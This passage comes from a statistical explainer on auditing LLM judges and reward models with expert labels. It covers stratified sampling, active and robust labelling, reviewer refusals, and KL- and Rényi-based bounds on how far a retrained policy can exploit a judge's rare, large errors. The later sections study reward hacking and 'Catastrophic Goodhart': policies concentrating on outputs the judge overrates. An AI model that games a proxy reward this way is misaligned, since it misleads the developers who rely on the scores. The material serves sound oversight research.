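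Choi and colleagues ran a test closer to such an audit. They estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which they knew to be 80.54%, by sorting its answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and checking a random sample from each band. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only determines the bands. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels, 2.46 when larger bands got proportionally more, and 2.41 with the best allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than ignoring confidence. Most answers fell into a few bands, and the equal split used up labels on nearly empty bands. The best allocation was barely more accurate than the proportional one, and it relied on the true accuracy in each band, which a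 real auditor wouldn't know.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a related method, *active testing*, in 2021. It also chooses labels adaptively, but it uses a different estimator and aims to estimate the average loss of one fixed model precisely.

### Errors that the predictor does not expect

The best rule depends on s(x), which the developer can only estimate. If the estimate is too high for some outputs, the developer labels more of them than necessary. Underestimating s(x) is worse, because the affected outputs get a small ρ and each error found among them gets a very large weight. The worst case is an output that the judge gets wrong but to which the error predictor assigns a very low probability of error.

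In the earlier example, the judge is wrong on all 100 outputs in a group, and each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being labeled. If the predictor predicts no errors there, these outputs alone add a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.33 points for a simple random sample.

This problem can arise when the predictor is poor. In one experiment, Zrnic and Candès trained the model of political approval on only 10 survey responses. Active inference with that model needed about a sixth more labels than PPI with randomly chosen labels, judging by the savings they report against each method.

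The simplest protection is a floor on ρ. Zrnic and Candès mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones:

ρ_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) × ρ(x) + τ × n/N.

With 400 labels, 10,000 outputs and τ = 0.5, every output has at least a 2% chance of being labelled. The 100 unexpected errors then add about 0.7 points to the standard error instead of 3.2. The variance of the whole estimate is at most about twice the variance under uniform labelling, however wrong the predictor is.

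The floor raises the standard error only slightly when the predictor is good. Mixing the best split equally with uniform probabilities gives 270 easy labels and 130 hard ones, which raises the standard error from 1.02 to 1.05. The developer could make up the difference with about 7% more labels. The floor has a larger effect on the number of errors the experts find, which falls from 58 to about 44.

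Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose how far to move from the targeted probabilities toward uniform ones, while keeping the expected number of labels fixed. In the version they recommend, the labeling probability ρ is proportional to the targeted probability raised to the power 1 − c, where c runs from 0 (fully targeted) to 1 (uniform). They label an initial batch, train a model to predict the size of the errors, and look for the value of c with the lowest estimated variance.

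That estimate would be misleading if the error model were wrong. If the targeted probabilities came from the same model, using them unchanged would always appear best. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the largest variance possible if the predicted errors were off by a limited amount, and choose the point where that variance is smallest. They set the limit by cross-validation, and a larger limit moves the probabilities closer to uniform.

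In one simulation with 1,400 labels for 7,000 records, the predicted errors were too small in one region and too large elsewhere. Targeted labelling was as precise as 1,213 random labels, a loss of 13%, while robust sampling was as precise as 1,491, a gain of 6.5%. The researchers also estimated political bias and misinformation in texts, using GPT-4o's answers as predictions and its stated confidence to choose which texts people would label. That confidence was often too high, which made some probabilities tiny and the targeted estimates unstable. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative. The formal guarantee holds only in large samples and requires a good estimate of the best point on the path. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a badly chosen limit can leave the probabilities too close to uniform or too far from it.

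*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes OPAL, a method that learns a smooth curve for turning an uncertainty score into a labelling probability. OPAL chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance of the analyst's estimate, such as a comparison between two groups. Smoothing keeps the probabilities from following every small irregularity in the scores.

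Ma and Candès tested OPAL on 19,596 patients with chest X-rays, using an existing model's predictions to compare how common enlarged hearts were above and below age 40. Its estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many random labels without predictions. Part of that gain comes from the predictions, so the figure isn't comparable with the 6.5% for robust sampling, which Li and colleagues measured against random labels *with* predictions. OPAL was also more precise than both uniform labelling with predictions and labelling in proportion to uncertainty. But a curve based on one score can't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct predictions with the same score, so it matters how low the curve goes.

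### Checking the outputs that nobody flagged

Confident mistakes are especially easy to miss when the proxy is used to flag rare cases and experts check only the cases it flags.

In an economics example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters flagged which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. About 13% of the postings were remote, and the model missed 55% of those. It hardly ever flagged an on-site job as remote, so a check of the flagged postings would have shown high precision.

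The model tended to catch remote jobs when remote work was mentioned at the top of a short posting, and to miss them when it was mentioned once in a long one. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that the model caught, so the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too small. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of this bias disappeared.

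A random check of 250 postings would include about 18 remote postings that the model missed (0.13 × 0.55 × 250) and 15 that it caught. The estimated miss rate would depend on about 33 postings and have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. Dividing the misses by kind of job to compare them would leave only a handful in each group.

Farahat therefore groups the postings by how likely the model is to flag a job with their characteristics, and samples flagged and unflagged postings separately within each group. Unflagged postings are sampled most heavily in the groups where the model is most likely to have missed remote jobs. The analysis uses the difference between the model's label and the reader's label on each sampled posting, and doesn't assume that the model's error rates are unrelated to pay.

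Even with this arrangement, most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group of unflagged postings, where one reading can stand for 300 others, so a single careless reading can noticeably change the estimate. Farahat uses two readers and a written rule, and hides the salary from them. When a reader could see the salary, the relationship between pay and their remote labels was about three times as steep as when they couldn't, although Farahat calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. For the same reason, doctors auditing a judge shouldn't see its score before they give their own.

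### Labelling in several waves

To place labels well, the developer needs to know where errors are hard to predict, but often learns this only from labels. The developer can label a small random batch, study its errors, and use them to place the next batch. Pooling the labels as if their placement had been fixed from the start can then bias the results.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of answers about some topic. Doctors check 10 of them at random. If they find no errors, the developer records an error rate of 0% and collects no more labels. Otherwise the doctors check 90 more, and the developer calculates the error rate from all 100. The first 10 contain no errors about 35% of the time, so the average estimate over many such topics is 6.9%. This is below the true 10% because the extra labels correct estimates that start too high by chance, but not those that start at zero.

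*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) provides weights and confidence intervals for this kind of audit. With two waves, let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be an output's labelling probabilities in each wave. The developer decides in advance what share of the estimate to assign to each wave, c₁ and c₂, which must add up to 1. An output that experts label in the first wave counts c₁/ρ₁ times. One that they first label in the second wave counts c₂/((1 − ρ₁) × ρ₂) times, where 1 − ρ₁ is the chance that the first wave missed it.

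For instance, the developer could spread 400 labels over two waves, labelling 1% of all outputs in the first, then 1.75% of the easy outputs and 8% of the hard ones in the second. If c₁ is a quarter and c₂ three-quarters, each output from the first wave has a weight of 25. In the second wave, each new hard output has a weight of about 9.5 and each new easy one about 43. On average, these weights add up to 2,000 hard outputs and 8,000 easy ones. Because c₁ and c₂ are fixed, chance results in the first wave can't change how much the second wave counts, and because ρ₂ is always above zero, no topic is excluded.

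The usual confidence intervals assume that outputs are independent, but here the chance of labelling one output depends on what experts found in others. Kluger and Bates prove that their intervals are valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the labelling probabilities in every wave stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

A simpler option is to use the first batch only for planning and leave it out of the estimate, though the estimate then uses fewer labels. Another is to have software go through the outputs one at a time, deciding whether to label each one based only on what it has learned so far. Zrnic and Candès offer a version of this that retrains the predictor along the way. When they started with the model trained on 10 survey responses and updated it after every 100 new ones, they needed 30–35% fewer labels than PPI with random labels. However, the software can't return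 to an output it has passed over, even if later labels show that it was worth checking, whereas Kluger and Bates's method allows it to go back.

### Adding a random audit to labels that already exist

Many developers already have gold labels that reviewers chose for unknown reasons. They can keep them. Each old label shows the judge's error on its own output, however somebody came to choose it, so the developer only needs an estimate for the outputs that have no label. A random sample of those provides one:

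error rate = (errors among old labels + number unlabelled × error rate in the new sample) / N.

In the earlier example of reviewers who skipped the most confused outputs, the 1,640 labels contained 36 errors. The other 8,360 outputs contain 724 errors, a rate of 8.7%. If experts label a random 200 of them, the estimate averages (36 + 724)/10,000, or 7.6%, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, or about 1.3 if the experts instead label 100 easy and 100 hard outputs and the developer weights each group by its size. The developer doesn't need to know why the first reviewers skipped those outputs. The old labels can also help train g, which makes the new audit more precise without affecting its validity.

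A small random audit can narrow the worst-case bounds from the previous section, which were 16.4% and 88.8% for SWE-bench Verified. Suppose engineers reviewed a random 50 of the 362 unaudited problems and found faults in 5. The estimated share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark would be about 24%, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 32%.

### When reviewers decline hard cases

All these methods assume that experts grade every output the software selects. If experts can decline, the real labelling probability is ρ multiplied by the chance they accept, which nobody set or recorded. Labels can then be missing not at random, even in an audit with planned probabilities.

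Suppose the developer uses the best split, and the doctors receive 180 hard outputs, of which the judge got 54 wrong. The doctors decline 27 of those 54 because the answers are too confusing to grade, and they decline 13 of the other 126. The judge is wrong on 19% of the 140 hard outputs they grade. If the developer treats these as typical of all hard outputs, the estimate of the judge's overall error rate is 5.5% instead of 7.6%. Letting the doctors replace each declined output with another is worse, because the audit then reaches its planned size and nothing shows that any outputs were declined.

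If the developer has recorded the refusals, they can at least calculate bounds. Depending on how many of the 40 declined outputs the judge got wrong, the estimate lies between 4.6% and 9.0%, before allowing for sampling noise. To narrow this range, the developer can send a random 20 of the 40 to a panel with more time or expertise, and count each result twice. The panel would find the judge wrong on about 13 or 14 of them, which brings the estimate back to 7.6% on average. If the panel can't grade some of the 20 either, the developer needs bounds only for the outputs they represent.

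## What does biased labelling do to estimates of rare, large errors?

A mistake that affects one output in 1,000 barely changes a judge's error rate or mean error. But if the judge badly overrates that output, a model trained to earn high scores may learn to produce it often. Before retraining, a developer can use the moment-generating function, M(t), to put an upper bound on how much the judge would overrate the new model's outputs on average. M(t) is the average of exp(t·e) over the reference policy's outputs, where e is the amount by which the judge overrates an output, so a few large errors can account for most of it. If reviewers skip those outputs, the estimated bound can be far too low.

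### A limit on the error of a retrained model

The limit depends on how far the retrained model moves from the reference policy. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the retrained model to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the retrained model's outputs. Identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. Choosing the highest-scoring of 19 answers gives at most about 2.0.

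Let p and q be the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to an output, and write E_p and E_q for averages over their outputs. Then

t × E_p[e] − KL = E_p[log(exp(t·e) × q/p)] ≤ log E_p[exp(t·e) × q/p] ≤ log E_q[exp(t·e)] = log M(t).

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The second holds because multiplying by q/p turns an average over the new policy's outputs into one over the reference policy's. If the KL divergence is at most K, then for every t above zero,

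mean error under the new policy ≤ (K + log M(t)) / t.

*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) calls this kind of result a transportation lemma. The result is useful here because every term on the right-hand side except K describes the reference policy, whose outputs the developer already has.

If errors are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log M(t) is μt + σ²t²/2. The limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals μ + σ√(2K). For a judge with a mean error of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.3, a policy with K = 2 could have a mean error of up to 3.5. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same square-root limit on gains in reward and shows that it depends on how thin the reward's tail is under the reference policy, so the limit can fail when errors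 are rare and large.

### One bad output in 1,000

Suppose one output in 1,000 gets a 10 from the judge and deserves a 0. The judge and the doctors both give every other output a 5. Then M(1) is 0.999 + 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 23.0, and log M(1) is 3.14. The bad outputs are 0.1% of the population but contribute 96% of M(1).

With K = 2 and t = 1, the limit on the mean error is (2 + 3.14)/1 = 5.14. To see how much error is really possible, suppose a new policy writes bad outputs a share p of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

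p × log(p/0.001) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/0.999),

which reaches 2 when p is 0.386. The mean error is then 3.86. A model trained only to raise its score within K = 2 would end up here, since the bad outputs are the only ones that score above 5. Its average score would rise from 5.0 to 6.9, while the doctors' average would fall from 5.0 to 3.1. (The normal formula, with this population's standard deviation of 0.32, would have put the limit at 0.64.)

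The table shows what a developer would calculate from a very large set of labels, depending on how often reviewers label bad outputs compared with the rest.

| Reviewers label bad outputs | log M(1) from the labels | Limit at t = 1 | Lowest limit over all t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as often | 5.39 | 7.39 | 5.80 |
| Equally often | 3.14 | 5.14 | 3.86 |
| A tenth as often | 1.16 | 3.16 | 2.82 |
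| Never | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Both limits in each of the last two rows are too low, because a permitted policy reaches 3.86. Labelling the bad outputs a tenth as often lowers the measured mean error only from 0.010 to 0.001, a change too small to notice on a 10-point scale, but it lowers the limit at t = 1 by two points. Labelling them too often leaves the limit valid but looser than necessary.

Searching for the best t makes an underestimate worse. If none of the labelled outputs are bad, the calculated limit is 2/t, so choosing a large enough t makes it seem certain that no policy will have any error.

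The limit covers every policy within K, and some do much less harm. Choosing the highest-scoring of 19 answers is always within K = 2, apart from rounding, but at least one of the 19 is bad only 1.9% of the time, so the mean error is 0.19. (If ties are broken at random, the KL divergence here is only about 0.04, because all the other answers score 5 and the choice among them changes nothing.)

### Why random labels often miss the tail

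Random labels remove the bias in the estimate of M(t), but a few hundred are usually too few. In the example, 500 random labels include no bad outputs with probability 0.61, and the estimate of log M(1) is then 0. The estimate is 3.81 with one bad output and 4.49 with two. No sample of 500 gives an estimate close to the true value of 3.14.

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2018), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, describe the general problem. As t grows, the largest observed error comes to dominate the sum of exponentials. With n labels, the estimate of log M(t) approaches

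t × (largest observed error) − log n,

which is a straight line in t, whatever the true curve does. When the developer takes the lowest limit over all t, the result therefore can't exceed the largest error that the experts happened to see.

Rohwer and colleagues calculate the critical t, where this artificial straight line begins. For normal errors, it is roughly √(log n)/σ, where n is the number of labels and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With 400 labels and a standard deviation of 1.3, that is about 1.9. Because the critical t grows with the square root of a logarithm, doubling it would take 400⁴ labels, or about 26 billion. If the errors have an exponential tail, the critical t doesn't depend on the number of labels. If the tail follows a power law, such as 1/x³, the critical t is zero.

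Ordinary error bars fail at half the critical t. The variance of exp(t·e) is M(2t) − M(t)², so an error bar at t requires a good estimate of M at 2t. For the judge with normal errors and K = 2, the best t is about 1.5, which is between half the critical value and the critical value. In this range, Rohwer and colleagues recommend splitting the sample into batches, estimating log M(t) in each, and using the spread between batches as the error bar. At t = 1.5, most of M(t) comes from errors about two standard deviations above the mean, and only about 9 of the 400 labels would have errors at least that high.

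In their work on extreme temperatures, Ragone and Bouchet (2019, *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models*) trust an estimate only if the largest observation contributes no more than half of it. A developer can apply this check to labels, but it gives a warning only when the sample contains a large error. If one of the 500 labelled cases has a large error, that case contributes 98% of the estimate of M(1), and the estimate fails the check. If none does, each case contributes 0.2%, and an estimate that is too low by a factor of 23 passes.

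When errors have a maximum, the true log M(t) becomes nearly straight at large t, as its estimate does. Rohwer and colleagues show that estimates can then be accurate with few observations. Their example uses only 20, but the higher of its two possible values occurs 40% of the time. If that value occurred 0.1% of the time, 20 labels would almost always miss it.

More generally, Duffy and Williamson (2015), in *Estimating large deviation rate functions*, prove that the estimated curve approaches the true M(t) as independent random observations accumulate, whatever their distribution. This holds even if M(t) is infinite for some t, because they measure closeness by comparing the regions above the two curves inside a bounded window. An estimate that is finite everywhere can therefore be close to a curve that becomes infinite at some point, provided the estimate rises steeply enough there. But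 two curves can be close in this sense and still differ at the t the developer wants to use.

The theorem also doesn't give the number of labels a particular audit needs. For bounded errors, the chance of a given misestimate falls exponentially as labels accumulate. For normal errors, Duffy and Williamson find that the chance of some wrong curves falls more slowly. Their proof requires independent draws from the population of interest. If the labelling probability ρ varies with the error, the estimate instead approaches E[ρ·exp(t·e)]/E[ρ], which is how a very large set of labels can give 1.16 rather than 3.14.

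### Weighting and placing labels for the tail

If labels are missing at random and positivity holds, inverse probability weighting corrects M(t) as it does any other average. With Lᵢ marking labelled outputs as before, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ exp(t·eᵢ) / ρ(xᵢ).

Squaring one term gives Lᵢ exp(2t·eᵢ)/ρ(xᵢ)², which averages to E[exp(2t·e)/ρ(x)]. If the outputs are independent draws from the reference policy and a separate random draw decides each label, the variance of the estimate is

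(1/N) × { E[exp(2t·e)/ρ(x)] − M(t)² }.

At t = 1, each extra point of error multiplies an output's contribution to the first term by e², or 7.4. Labelling outputs with large errors less often than others therefore makes the estimate much worse, even when the developer knows every labelling probability. Suppose a log has a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad, and the developer plans 500 labels but gives bad outputs a tenth of the usual chance of being labelled. About 95% of such audits would include no bad outputs, and the weighted estimate of log M(1) would then be about 0.

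The variance is lowest when the rule from the previous section is applied to exp(t·e) instead of e. Without a predictor of exp(t·e), the rule makes the labelling probability ρ(x) proportional to √E[exp(2t·e) | x]. If the record x determined the error exactly, each extra point of error would multiply this probability by exp(t), or about 2.7 at t = 1.

Suppose software flags 1% of outputs as suspicious, and the flagged outputs include 90% of the bad ones. About 9% of flagged outputs are then bad, compared with one in 9,900 unflagged outputs. At t = 1, the rule makes a flagged output about 30 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one, so about 115 of 500 labels go to flagged outputs and 385 to unflagged ones. The experts find about 10 bad outputs among the flagged ones. In 96% of audits they find none among the unflagged ones, and the estimate of log M(1) is then typically about 3.04.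 Missing the tenth of bad outputs that are unflagged lowers the logarithm by only about 0.1.

The audit gives a good estimate but only a weak upper bound. It found no bad outputs among 385 unflagged ones, so at 95% confidence, up to 0.8% of unflagged outputs could be bad. At that rate, a policy with K = 2 could reach a mean error of about 5.6.

Refusals also lower the estimate. If the experts decline to label half of the bad flagged outputs and the developer treats the rest as typical, log M(1) falls to about 2.4.

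### What a limited scale can guarantee

On a scale from 0 to 10, no error can be more than 10 points, so M(t) is always finite, and a developer can bound it even when the labels reveal no errors. If 500 random labels all show zero error, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge overrates at most 0.6% of outputs. In the worst case, each of those has an error of 10, so M(t) is at most 0.994 + 0.006 × exp(10t). For K = 2, the lowest limit over all t is then about 5.3 points.

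That limit is valid but high, and more labels lower it slowly. About 3,000 random labels without an error would lower it to 3.9, and about 800,000 would lower it to 2. Restricting how far the new policy can move takes far fewer labels, since the original 500 give a limit of about 1.9 with K = 0.5.

If nobody knows how the labels were selected, the limit is almost useless. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs have labels and all 500 have zero error. In the worst case, every unlabelled output has an error of 10, the highest the scale permits. A policy that produces only unlabelled outputs makes each of them 1/0.95 times as likely as before, so its KL divergence is log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Any K above that allows a mean error of 10. With K = 2, the labels would have to cover more than 86% of the population to rule this out. The limit doesn't narrow steadily as the labelled share grows, as worst-case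 bounds on an error rate do, because a retrained model can concentrate on the unlabelled outputs.

### Errors with no upper limit

Many reward models have no maximum score, so their errors may not have a maximum either. Proxy error is *heavy-tailed* if, for every t above zero, exp(t·x) × P(e > x) grows without bound as x increases. M(t) is at least as large as that product at every x, so when the error is heavy-tailed, M(t) is infinite for every such t, and the limit on mean error is infinite too.

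Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the problem is real and not merely a weakness of the formula. If the error is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily large mean error and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To construct one, choose a large threshold x and raise the chance of an error above x to c/x, keeping the relative chances on each side of x unchanged. If errors can't be negative, the mean error is then at least c. The KL divergence is roughly

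(c/x) × log( (c/x) / P(e > x) ).

The table shows what it takes to reach a mean error of at least 10 under a heavy-tailed distribution, P(e > x) = 1/x³, and a light-tailed one, P(e > x) = e⁻ˣ.

| Threshold x | New chance of an error above x | KL divergence, tail 1/x³ | KL divergence, tail e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

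With the heavy tail, huge errors are common enough that a tiny change in the policy makes them more likely. With the exponential tail, they are so rare that making them more likely requires a policy change of about 10, no matter how high the threshold is.

If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can earn a very high average score while its outputs are no better than the reference policy's. The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training may lead to a different policy with a high score. They also prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise quality indefinitely if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, but they doubt that independence holds in practice.

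They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, both small by current standards. One was Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for high-scoring strings and found one that scored 2.24, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

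These results are reassuring about the scores, but they don't show how the errors behave, because the researchers had no gold labels. A light-tailed score can still have heavy-tailed error if some outputs are disastrously bad, for example when the gold label is money gained or lost. For the same reason, capping the proxy score limits the error e only if the gold label can't fall without limit. Kwa and colleagues think such a mismatch between the tails of the score and the error is unlikely.

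Labels alone can't rule out a heavy tail. In any population, replacing one output in 50,000 with one whose error comes from a heavy-tailed distribution makes M(t) infinite for every t above zero. But 500 random labels will miss all the replaced outputs 99% of the time, and will then look just like labels from the original population. For any finite number of labels, a small enough share of replaced outputs will probably be missed and still make M(t) infinite. A finite upper limit on M(t) therefore requires an assumption from outside the labels, such as a maximum error or a particular shape for the tail.

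Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, assume a tail shape and replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily than KL does when it makes rare outputs much more likely. They prove finite limits on reward for some heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, strong versions of this penalty kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

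A simple case shows why this can work. Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, is the logarithm of E_q[(p/q)²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

mean error under the new policy ≤ √( exp(D₂) × E_q[e²] ).

This limit requires only a finite average squared error, so it can hold even when M(t) is infinite. It still depends on representative labels. In the one-in-1,000 example, the average squared error is 0.1, and a policy with D₂ = 2 has a mean error of at most 0.86. If reviewers label the bad outputs a tenth as often, the measured average squared error falls to 0.01 and the calculated limit falls to 0.27, but a policy with D₂ = 2 can still have a mean error of 0.81.
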